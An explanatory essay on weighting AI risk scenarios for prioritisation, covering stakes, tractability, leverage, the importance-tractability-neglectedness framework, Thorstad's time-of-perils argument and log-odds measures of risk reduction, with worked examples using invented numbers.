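# Stakes and tractability in the weighting of AI risk scenarios

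## Stakes, tractability and leverage defined

Scenario weighting is a method for deciding where to spend effort on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence when nobody knows how its development will go. A planner lists a set of mutually exclusive scenarios, gives each a probability, and estimates how much good a given amount of work would do in each. Funders, researchers and policy staff can then compare projects that would help in different scenarios. They often express the estimate of good done as a single figure, leverage, which is stakes multiplied by tractability. The stakes of a scenario are the difference in value between a good and a bad outcome there, regardless of whether anyone can affect which occurs. Tractability is how far one more unit of effort shifts the outcome.

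The bad outcome in most of these calculations is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. The scenarios usually differ in takeoff speed, timelines, or both. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it; a slow takeoff gives institutions more warning of a problem before they need a solution. Timelines are how long it will take AI to reach a stated level, which varies between writers. *Broad Timelines*, an essay on AI forecasting, uses the point when AI dramatically changes civilisation, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress, on the grounds that most plans need to produce results before then.

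### Why planners weight scenarios

Work that is valuable in one scenario can be nearly worthless in another. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research and development is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to high-school students does little if the date is 2027, because the students will not have started their careers. Supporting a candidate for junior political office also does little in that scenario, because the candidate needs time to reach a more influential post. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques look most valuable if the date is 2027.

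Some work is useful whether AI arrives sooner or later. For example, a research community that forms around short timelines can turn to other problems if AI takes longer to arrive. But Forethought also points out that postponing all long-timeline work has drawbacks, so a planner with a limited budget still has to decide how much weight to give each scenario.

The scenarios also need to be joint, combining variables that are correlated, such as timelines and takeoff speed. Forethought argues that short timelines and fast takeoff tend to go together, because if each step of AI progress is hard, expensive or slow, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly after it arrives. A planner who treats timelines and takeoff speed as independent will give too much probability to combinations such as a fast takeoff in 2045.

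### The basic formula

Take one scenario, with a takeover risk *r*. Let *G* be the value of the future without a takeover and *B* its value with one. The stakes are *S* = *G* − *B*, and the expected value of the future in that scenario is

(1 − *r*) × *G* + *r* × *B* = *G* − *r* × *S*

If a unit of effort lowers *r* by some amount Δ*r*, the expected value rises by *S* × Δ*r*. Multiplying by the probability of the scenario, and adding up over all scenarios, gives the basic formula:

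**expected impact = sum over scenarios of (probability × stakes × absolute risk reduction)**

Absolute risk reduction is the number of percentage points by which an effort lowers the probability of catastrophe. Relative risk reduction is the share of the existing risk that the effort removes. Lowering a risk from 10% to 9% is an absolute reduction of one percentage point and a relative reduction of 10%.

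A project that helps in only one scenario has one non-zero term in the sum, while a more general project has several. A scenario's weight is the size of its term for a unit of effort aimed at that scenario.

For simplicity, the formula assumes that effort changes the risk within each scenario but not the scenarios' probabilities or stakes. Forethought relaxes the assumption about stakes by separating two kinds of impact. Takeover impact is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover, which matches the formula if a future under AI control has zero value. Trajectory impact is the improvement in the value of the future without a takeover, multiplied by the probability of avoiding one. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power would have trajectory impact. The formula covers only takeover impact, and it takes the stakes as given, although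 what goes into them is open to dispute.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Multiplying stakes by risk reduction follows a method that charitable funders worked out for comparing causes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed it around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. In May 2013, GiveWell (2013) described a programme of short investigations, at around 20 hours each, into causes such as the detection of near-earth asteroids. It was looking for causes that combined humanitarian significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy", meaning that other funders had put too little into them.

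A year later, Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* applied the criteria to American policy as importance, tractability and crowdedness. Importance was the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large policy "victory", tractability was the prospect of achieving one, and crowdedness was how much of the existing advocacy pushed for similar goals. Karnofsky thought his team could sort causes only into coarse classes of importance, and even that with limited confidence. So he looked for causes that stood out clearly on one criterion and compared well on the other two with causes that stood out on the same one, rather than multiplying the criteria together.

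He also warned that the criteria overlap. Nobody can judge the size of a victory without some idea of what is possible, so an estimate of importance already includes a judgement about tractability. The same overlap occurs when someone calls an AI scenario important partly because effort there could make a difference.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, developed the quantitative version. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) models a funder who pays for research without knowing how much work a solution will take. If *z* is the total spending on the problem so far, an extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by *k*/*z*, where *k* is a constant. If *B* is the benefit of having the solution this year instead of next, the expected benefit of the dollar is *kB*/*z*. GiveWell and the careers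 organisation 80,000 Hours were already using an informal three-factor model, and Cotton-Barratt observed that the terms matched its factors: *B* is the scale of the problem, 1/*z* its neglectedness and *k* its tractability.

In the simplest form of the model, *k* equals *p*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *p* is the probability of success by the time total spending rises from its current level, *z*, to *y*. Cotton-Barratt applied a variant that uses annual instead of total spending to nuclear fusion. He assumed spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time funders had spent 100 times as much as they had so far. Under these assumptions, each extra dollar produced about $22 of benefit. If the same chance of success required 10,000 times as much spending, the logarithm would double and the benefit would fall only to about $11. He concluded that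 tractability may matter less than scale and neglectedness, because even a large error in estimating difficulty changes the result little. He made an exception for problems that are probably impossible or certainly a long way from a solution, where low tractability can outweigh the other factors. That exception matters for any AI scenario in which people doubt that work done in advance can help at all.

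The version in common use has three ratios. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, credits them to Cotton-Barratt in late 2014, although his post of that December has the expression *kB*/*z* and not the ratios themselves:

| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
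| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar |

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person or dollar, because "% of the problem solved" cancels between importance and tractability, and "% increase in resources" cancels between tractability and neglectedness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of value, so each 1% is worth 10. Funders now spend $2 million on it, and a 10% increase would solve another 0.5% of the problem, or 0.05% for each 1% increase. One extra dollar is an increase of 0.00005%, so the product is 10 × 0.05 × 0.00005, or 0.000025 units per dollar. Dividing value by spending gives the same figure, since an extra $200,000 solves 0.5% of the problem, which is worth 5 units, and 5 ÷ 200,000 is 0.000025.

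The cancellation is a matter of definition. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that the product is correct whatever the relation between spending and results, so it doesn't by itself show how much further work would achieve. Neglectedness counts in favour of a problem only on the added assumption that returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt gave a theoretical argument for this assumption in another post in the same series. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and isn't strongly related to their benefit. If people solve the easier ones first, they will find about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, with about the same total benefit, so each doubling of total resources yields roughly the same gain. Returns are then logarithmic, and an extra dollar is worth half as much once total spending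 has doubled. The approximation is weakest near the beginning and end of a field, and work on AI takeover may well be near its beginning.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turned the ratios into a scoring system, using "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability. The scores are logarithmic, with two points standing for a factor of ten, so users can add them instead of multiplying the factors. Solvability is the share of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would be expected to solve. 80,000 Hours considers it typically the hardest of the three to score because it depends on predicting the future, while the other two rest more on what people can measure now. The organisation adopted the precise definitions partly because the informal ones led to double counting.

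For AI scenarios, the framework reduces to two factors. The first is the stakes, which correspond to importance. The second is the absolute risk reduction per unit of effort, which combines tractability and neglectedness as the ratios define them, because what matters is the effect of the next unit of work given what others have already done. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) remarks that it would be natural to call this whole effect tractability, and that treating neglectedness as a separate factor is a tradition that is sometimes useful. From here on, tractability has this wider meaning, and neglectedness is one of the things that raise it.

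### Senses of "leverage"

Writers on prioritisation use the word leverage in at least four ways.

Karnofsky used "leverage" in the everyday sense of moving something larger than oneself. Governments have far larger budgets and powers than philanthropists, so a modest grant that changes a policy can have a large effect.

MacAskill and colleagues gave it a technical meaning, the ratio of marginal to average returns. Let *X* be progress on a problem and *W* the work already done, and let *W*₀ be the total work needed to reach the full solution *X*₀. Leverage is then

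(d*X*/d*W*) ÷ (*X*₀/*W*₀)

If a problem needs 1,000 person-years in all, the average person-year solves 0.1% of it. If the next person-year would solve 0.3%, three times the average, leverage is 3. Leverage was meant to replace neglectedness with a quantity that also makes sense when returns do not diminish. With linear returns, leverage is always 1, however few people work on the problem, because the next person-year achieves as much as the average one. Leverage does not depend on the value of solving the problem.

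In discussions of AI timelines, "leverage" often covers several considerations. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argues that short timelines have more leverage because they are currently more neglected, it is easier to target work at a world that has changed less, and the near future is easier to think about concretely. The commenter also argues that short timelines are riskier, and that riskier worlds are "more leveraged for most interventions", but adds that this point depends on their own views of the risk and of the best interventions. Most of these reasons concern tractability. The level of risk is harder to classify, because in the basic formula it is not part of the stakes or, directly, of the reduction that a unit of effort achieves.

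Forethought defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy given that a scenario occurs, and estimates it apart from the probability of the scenario. That is the sense used from here on, for a single unit of effort:

**leverage = stakes × absolute risk reduction**

The weight of a scenario is its probability multiplied by its leverage. Separating the two matters because people can agree on one and disagree on the other. Two planners may both think that an hour of work would do more good in a 2027 scenario than in a 2035 one, and still make opposite plans because one considers the 2027 scenario very unlikely.

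### Two ways of accounting

There are two consistent ways to calculate leverage, and they differ in where the existing level of risk appears.

The first multiplies the stakes by the absolute risk reduction, as above. The second starts from the exposed loss, which is the probability of catastrophe in the scenario multiplied by the stakes, and multiplies that by the relative risk reduction. Since the relative reduction is the absolute one divided by the existing risk, the risk cancels:

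(*r* × *S*) × (Δ*r*/*r*) = *S* × Δ*r*

Either method is sound if both factors come from the same method. Multiplying the exposed loss by the absolute reduction counts the risk twice, and multiplying the stakes by the relative reduction leaves it out.

This mistake is easy to make because many people also call the exposed loss "stakes". The 80,000 Hours scoring system uses the second method when applied to AI takeover. Its scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem, which is the exposed loss, and its solvability is a fraction of the remaining problem, which is a relative reduction. MacAskill and colleagues describe the same choice for charitable work in general. One can track absolute or proportional changes in a measure of progress, and the definition of importance has to change accordingly.

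The evidence determines which method is more convenient. An engineer who expects a monitoring system to catch one takeover attempt in twenty has in effect estimated a relative reduction in risk, which should be multiplied by the exposed loss. A forecaster who thinks a treaty would lower the risk from 12% to 10% has estimated an absolute reduction of two percentage points, which should be multiplied by the stakes.

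### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and only two scenarios. Fast takeoff has a probability of 0.3 and a takeover risk of 60%. Slow takeoff has a probability of 0.7 and a takeover risk of 10%. The stakes are 100 units of value in the fast case and 130 in the slow one. A unit of effort aimed at fast takeoff removes 0.1% of the risk there, and a unit aimed at slow takeoff removes 1% of the risk there.

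| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Takeover risk | 60% | 10% |
| Stakes | 100 | 130 |
| Exposed loss (risk × stakes) | 60 | 13 |
| Relative risk reduction per unit | 0.1% | 1% |
| Absolute risk reduction per unit | 0.06 points | 0.1 points |
| Leverage | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Probability × leverage | 0.018 | 0.091 |

In the first method, the unit aimed at fast takeoff lowers the risk from 60% to 59.94%, which gives 0.0006 × 100 = 0.06. The unit aimed at slow takeoff lowers it from 10% to 9.9%, which gives 0.001 × 130 = 0.13. The second method gives the same results, since 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 and 13 × 0.01 = 0.13.

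Fast takeoff has 4.6 times the exposed loss of slow takeoff but gets only 17% of the total weight, about a fifth of what slow takeoff gets. A planner who weighted the scenarios by expected damage alone (probability times exposed loss) would get 18 for fast takeoff and 9.1 for slow, and would put two thirds of the weight on fast takeoff. Slow takeoff gets more weight because its relative risk reduction is ten times as large.

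These weights apply to the next unit of effort, so they do not translate directly into shares of a budget. If returns diminish, additional money for slow takeoff funds the cheapest reductions first, and the 1% figure falls as spending grows. The ranking also depends heavily on the least certain input, the share of fast-takeoff risk that a unit of effort removes. If that share were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the two scenarios would have almost equal weight.

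## What counts as the stakes of a scenario

When people call an AI scenario "high stakes", they may mean that disaster is likely in it (a high *r* in the basic formula), that a disaster would destroy a great deal of value (a high *S*), or that the future would be very good without one (a high *G*). Each of the three scenarios below, which use invented numbers, has the highest value of a different one of these variables.

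| Scenario | Takeover risk *r* | Value without takeover *G* | Value with takeover *B* | Stakes *S* = *G* − *B* | Gain from lowering *r* by one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely takeover | 60% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Excellent future | 10% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Terrible takeover | 10% | 50 | −50 | 100 | 1.0 |

Only *S* belongs in the formula as the stakes, because including *r* as well would count the risk twice. Using *G* alone ignores the value of the world after a takeover. A planner who used *G* alone would rank the excellent future first, but a point of risk reduction gains least there because the world would still be worth 70 after a takeover.

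### The value of the failed outcome

Many calculations set *B* to zero. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) notes that, on many views, a takeover by misaligned AI is very unlikely to produce a future worth exactly zero. It therefore groups together all outcomes within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where 100% is the value of the best feasible future. Setting *B* to zero for these outcomes is harmless if the future without a takeover would be worth 10%, since it changes the stakes by at most a hundredth. If that future would be worth only 1%, it could change them by a tenth.

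*B* also depends on the kind of catastrophe. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other species, Forethought thinks another civilisation would more likely than not evolve on Earth. It also gives aliens about an even chance of settling this part of the universe. Either would replace some of the lost value. An AI system that took over and spread through space could prevent this by using the resources itself. Suppose that the human future is worth 100, a replacement civilisation is worth 40, and a universe that an AI has filled with worthless projects is worth 0. Humanity loses its future in both cases, but the stakes are 60 for the pandemic and 100 for the takeover.

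Some work directly raises *B*, the value of the future if AI takes over. Forethought suggests choosing the goals of AI systems so that even a system that disempowered humanity would produce a good future. The expected gain from this work is the takeover risk multiplied by the rise in *B*, so the work is most valuable where takeover is likely. It also lowers the stakes of preventing a takeover, because less value is lost if prevention fails.

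### The risks that remain

Avoiding a takeover secures the future only if nothing else destroys it. If the future would be worth 100 but another catastrophe has a 50% chance of ending it, *G* is 50. If someone else halves that risk to 25%, *G* rises to 75, and work against takeover becomes 50% more valuable without any change in the work.

Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in 2013 as the risk of premature human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's potential. People who think this risk is high usually conclude that reducing it is especially valuable. Thorstad (2023) argued in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk can make reducing it less valuable if the risk continues indefinitely.

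The simplest version of his argument uses a model that he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same probability of extinction, *r*. Extinction leaves nothing of value, and humanity realises a century's value only if it survives that century. Surviving the present century is therefore worth *v* for this century, plus (1 − *r*) × *v* for the next, plus (1 − *r*)² × *v* for the one after, and so on. The series adds up to

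*S* = *v*/*r*

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The absolute risk reduction is *f* × *r*, so the gain is

(*v*/*r*) × (*f* × *r*) = *f* × *v*

The level of risk cancels. A higher *r* increases the absolute reduction and lowers the value of surviving by the same factor. Removing a tenth of the risk, for example, gives these results:

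| | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes (*v*/*r*) | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Risk this century after the effort | 18% | 1.8% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Gain | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

The exposed loss is also the same in both columns, at exactly one century's value, so even an effort that removed all of this century's risk could gain no more than that. If an effort instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism lowers its value. One point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% a century and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

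Thorstad then relaxed the assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* × *v*/*r*. If it grows with the square of that number, the same reduction is worth *f* × *v* × (2 − *r*)/*r*². Growth raises the gain at every level of risk, but far more when risk is low. With quadratic growth, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5*v* at 20% a century and almost 50,000*v* at 0.2%. A permanent cut in risk helps less than one might expect. If every century has the same value and risk is 20% a century, cutting the risk by a tenth in this and every future century is worth only five ninths of a century's value.

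### The time of perils

The result depends on the danger continuing. Many people who worry about existential risk think instead that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which it has dangerous technologies and has not yet learned to manage them. Suppose the risk is *r* this century and falls permanently to a lower level, *r*ₗ, from the next century on. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r*ₗ, and removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains

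(*r*/*r*ₗ) × *f* × *v*

If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterwards, the stakes are 1,000*v* and the effort is worth 200 × *f* × *v*. In this case, greater pessimism about this century increases the gain. If this century's risk were 2%, the same proportional effort would be worth only 20 × *f* × *v*.

Thorstad accepts this calculation and shows how quickly the gain falls if the dangerous period lasts longer or the later risk is higher. The next table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a 20% risk in each dangerous century. The one-century column follows from his general formula.

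| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can expect a long and happy life afterwards, so spending heavily on safety makes sense. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever happens, so is better off enjoying the time left.

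Thorstad also doubts that the period of high risk will be short. Ord hopes that humanity will become prudent, patient and united as it matures, but Thorstad finds no explanation of how these virtues would reduce the risk so much and so quickly. A country with 5% of the world's population already has a reason to prevent extinction, and Thorstad reckons that a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason.

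In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic growth model, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they shift resources towards safety until the risk falls close to zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that consumption drives risk in the model, whereas pessimists mainly fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, but in practice each country would prefer others to pay for global safety.

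Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at about one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that already controlled the Earth. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of his argument, replies that constant risk is implausible for a very large population, because 10²⁰ people should be harder to kill than 10¹⁰. That is a good reason to expect risk to fall eventually, but not necessarily within a century or two, because a population that large would take a long time to grow.

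Another reply is that the time of perils can matter even if it is unlikely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that people should give a non-trivial probability to the risk per century falling to almost zero, perhaps because of very advanced AI. For example, suppose a planner gives a 10% chance to one dangerous century followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, and a 90% chance to a constant 20%. The expected gain is (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1) × *f* × *v*, or about 21 × *f* × *v*, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely possibility. Even with a 1% chance, the expected gain is about three times that of the constant-risk model.

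The low risk has to last, though. Suppose that after this century humanity has nine centuries at 0.1% risk each, then one at 20%, and that this cycle repeats. The same effort is then worth about 10 × *f* × *v* instead of 200 × *f* × *v*. A planner who relies on a small probability of safety has to say how much of that probability is for permanent safety and how much is for a long but temporary period of low risk.

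*High risk, low reward* leaves aside the argument that matters most for AI scenarios, that AI could itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If so, the stakes depend on the kind of world each scenario leads to when it goes well. Two scenarios could both have a 20% takeover risk and still differ tenfold in stakes, if one leaves a later risk of 0.1% per century and the other 1%. The takeover risk during the transition to advanced AI and the risk afterwards therefore need separate estimates, since a higher takeover risk raises the exposed loss while a higher later risk lowers the stakes.

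### If only people now alive count

So far the stakes have included everyone who might ever live, but some people give weight only to those who already exist. On that view, if a takeover killed everyone, about eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, whether takeoff was fast or slow. The stakes would be large but similar across scenarios, so the weighting would depend almost entirely on probability and tractability.

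These stakes can justify a great deal of effort. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. Forethought calculates that, at that rate, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all by 0.1 percentage points. Thorstad likewise allows that some efforts to reduce existential risk may benefit people alive today enough to justify their cost.

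The stakes are not quite equal, however, because people who avoid a takeover might gain more than an ordinary lifespan. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves dramatically. Considering only existing people, the paper finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Applied to scenario weighting, this comparison implies that the stakes fall somewhat when AI arrives later. If a seventh of today's population had died by then, a seventh fewer people could benefit. This difference is modest compared with those that can arise when future generations count, which the paper deliberately leaves out.

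### If the long-run future counts

When future generations count, the stakes depend on how good the future would be without a takeover. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people concerned with the long term have focused too much on survival and too little on how good the future would be if we survive. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the future would then be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. He says both figures are close to his own views.

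Eliminating the risk would make that mediocre future 20 percentage points more likely, a gain of 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Leaving the risk alone and making the future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk.

The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. Forethought gets 1.9 if survival has a 65% chance and the quality is 50%, and 9,801 if survival has a 99% chance and the quality is 1%. These figures compare solving each problem completely, so they do not measure what the next unit of effort would achieve. MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his view and claims only that improving the future deserves roughly the same priority as ensuring survival.

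His argument affects scenario weights because the future without a takeover could be much better in some scenarios than in others. The next table takes the probabilities and absolute risk reductions from the earlier worked example, with its invented numbers, and changes only the stakes:

| Stakes | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 20% |
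| Better future after slow takeoff | 5 | 20 | 6% |
| Better future after fast takeoff | 20 | 5 | 51% |

Fast takeoff's share is 6% if the qualities differ fourfold in one direction and about half if they differ fourfold in the other. A hundredfold difference would determine the ranking unless the other factors differed by a similar amount.

The risk of catastrophe and the quality of the future may also be correlated. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, the future would have 19% of the best feasible value and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world, the figures are 1% and 38%. Multiplying the average quality (10%) by the average risk (20%) gives an expected loss of 2% of the best feasible value, but the true figure is 0.38% in each world (2% × 19% and 38% × 1%). The averages therefore overstate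 the value of preventing catastrophe about fivefold, because most preventable catastrophes are in the badly run world, where the future is worth less. Estimating the stakes separately for each scenario avoids this error if the scenarios are fine enough to separate the two worlds.

The correlation could also run the other way, so that preventing a takeover matters most where the risk is high. If algorithms can become much more efficient than they are now, AI may improve faster and be more dangerous, but the same computing power could eventually produce more value. Forethought considers this argument weaker than the one about badly run worlds, but concedes that the point is debatable.

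How much quality varies depends partly on moral theory. Bostrom has defended maxipok, the rule that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule makes most sense if nearly all futures are either very good or close to worthless. This could be true if good enough civilisations gradually converge on the best path, as Bostrom has suggested they might, or if value has an upper limit that a peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people would nearly reach. On either view, every scenario that goes well has a similar *G*, and differences in quality barely affect the weights.

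Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects this picture, arguing that an immortal dictator could shape society in countless ways and might never want to do what is morally best, and that different groups might divide the universe's resources and use them very unequally. In one of its examples, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make every later period 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice, even though expected value falls from 99% to 95% of its level with no risk and no world government.

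All of these calculations assume that the future without a takeover is worth having. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter expects future humans to differ so much from people today that the future is neutral in expectation. Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, answers that they left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are unlikely or unimportant. The stakes depend on how *G* compares with *B*. If *G* is zero and *B* is negative, preventing a takeover is still valuable. If *G* is lower than *B*, the stakes are negative and reducing takeover risk makes the expected outcome worse.

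## What counts as tractability

Tractability, as used so far, is a marginal effect. It is the rate at which the risk falls as effort grows, −d*r*/d*E*, where *E* is the effort people have already put in. In everyday use, the word often refers instead to whether anyone could solve the problem at all, given enough time and money.

A solvable problem can have low tractability in the marginal sense. A comment on Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the example of a Covid-19 vaccine. When the disease appeared, raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference, because nobody could distribute a vaccine to billions of people for $2 million, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a large difference. A problem that nobody expects to solve, such as road deaths, can still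 be tractable in this sense, because each new crash barrier prevents some deaths.

An estimate of tractability includes the probability that the problem can be solved at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner sees a 20% chance that people can reliably control AI far more capable than themselves. The planner expects a research team to lower takeover risk by 0.5 percentage points if control is possible, and by nothing if it isn't. The team's expected effect is 0.1 percentage points, a fifth of what it would be if control were certain to be possible. This doubt doesn't reduce the value of work that doesn't depend on control being possible, such as a treaty to delay these systems.

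### Points, shares and log-odds

"Equally tractable" is still ambiguous, because people measure reductions in risk in percentage points, as a share of the existing risk, or in log-odds. If an event has probability *r*, its odds are *r*/(1 − *r*), and its log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A 60% risk has odds of 1.5, and a 99% risk has odds of 99.

The next table uses work that would lower a 10% risk to 9% as its reference point. It shows how much risk would remain after "equally tractable" work in scenarios with different starting risks.

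| Starting risk | Same fall in points | Same share of the risk removed | Same change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.89% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 60% | 59% | 54% | 57.2% |
| 99% | 98% | 89.1% | 98.9% |

The measures differ most for the 99% scenario. If equal tractability means an equal share, work on that scenario gains 9.9 points, more than anywhere else in the table, but if it means an equal change in log-odds, the work gains about a tenth of a point.

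The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework measures tractability by the share of a problem that a given amount of effort solves. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) points out that, on this definition, raising the chance of success from 98% to 99% is as tractable as raising it from 80% to 90%, since both halve the remaining risk. But the second gain is ten times larger in percentage points. Forethought calls the gain in percentage points per unit of effort "movability", and this is the quantity the basic formula requires.

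Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he proposed multiplying the fraction of the expected future lost to alignment failure by the elasticity of that loss to effort, meaning its percentage change for each 1% change in effort. He put the risk from alignment at around 10%. If the elasticity were 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, 1% more effort would remove 0.2% of the risk, or 0.02 percentage points.

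### The success curve

The relation between log-odds and percentage points follows from a short derivation. Let *L* be the log-odds of catastrophe, using natural logarithms:

*L* = ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) = ln *r* − ln(1 − *r*)

Differentiating gives

d*L*/d*r* = 1/*r* + 1/(1 − *r*) = 1/(*r* × (1 − *r*))

and therefore d*r*/d*L* = *r* × (1 − *r*). A small push that lowers the log-odds by *d* lowers the risk by approximately

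***r* × (1 − *r*) × *d***

Dividing by *r* gives the share of the risk that the push removes, (1 − *r*) × *d*. For a push of 0.1, the results are:

| Risk *r* | *r* × (1 − *r*) | Fall in risk | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.099 points | 9.9% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 points | 9% |
| 60% | 0.24 | 2.4 points | 4% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.099 points | 0.1% |

The approximation is within about 5% of the exact answer in every row. The push raises the probability of success by the same small amount at 1% and 99%, and by the most at 50%, where *r* × (1 − *r*) reaches 0.25. A graph of this probability against its log-odds is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Mathematicians call it the logistic curve, and people who discuss AI risk often call it the success curve.

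The formula is arithmetic, but the claim that a piece of work gives the same push at every level of risk is an assumption about the world. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if several independent safeguards all fail. The risk is then the product of their failure probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the risk, whatever its level. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) notes that when the overall probability is small, its log-odds are roughly the sum of the logarithms of the separate probabilities. For low risks, measuring work by the share of risk it removes therefore gives almost the same answer as measuring it by the change in log-odds.

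If survival requires people to solve several separate problems, the chance of survival is the product of the chances of solving each one. Doubling one of those chances doubles the chance of survival, perhaps from 1% to 2%. Log-odds fit this case well when the risk is high. They fit badly if the risk is high but a new safeguard would independently stop one takeover in twenty. This would lower a 99% risk to about 94%, far more than someone who thinks in log-odds would expect from a modest piece of work. A planner who rejects this result presumably thinks that whatever defeats the other safeguards would defeat the new one too.

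### An optimist and a pessimist

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on alignment, popularised log-odds in this debate. In a post on 1 April 2022 that was only partly an April Fool's joke, he argued that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment. He suggested that people aim instead to "die with dignity", with dignity measured by humanity's log-odds of survival. When the odds are very low, a project that doubles the chance of survival still leaves it near 0%, but earns about one bit of dignity, because a bit is a factor of two in the odds.

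Christiano replied that he disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims but liked the measure. He imagined researchers having a major success in understanding the knowledge inside an AI system, which also suggested ways of attacking other alignment problems. He supposed that his own estimate of the risk might then fall from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
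|---|---|---|
| Risk before and after | 20% → 10% | 99% → 98% |
| Odds before and after | 0.25 → 0.11 | 99 → 49 |
| Change in log-odds | 1.2 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Share of the risk removed | 50% | 1% |
| Fall in risk | 10 points | 1 point |

The two people's estimates nearly agree in log-odds but differ tenfold in percentage points. Christiano concluded that such disagreements combine two issues, how much the work helps solve the problem and how settled the outcome is regardless of the work. He thought log-odds mostly capture the first, and that people's real disagreement is about the second. In the formula for a small push, *d* represents how much the work helps and *r* × (1 − *r*) represents how open the outcome still is.

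Another comment compares alignment to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning the first digit gives 3.3 bits of information, because it rules out nine in ten of the possible combinations. This is true whether the lock has three dials or ten, but someone who thinks it has three will be much more hopeful about opening it.

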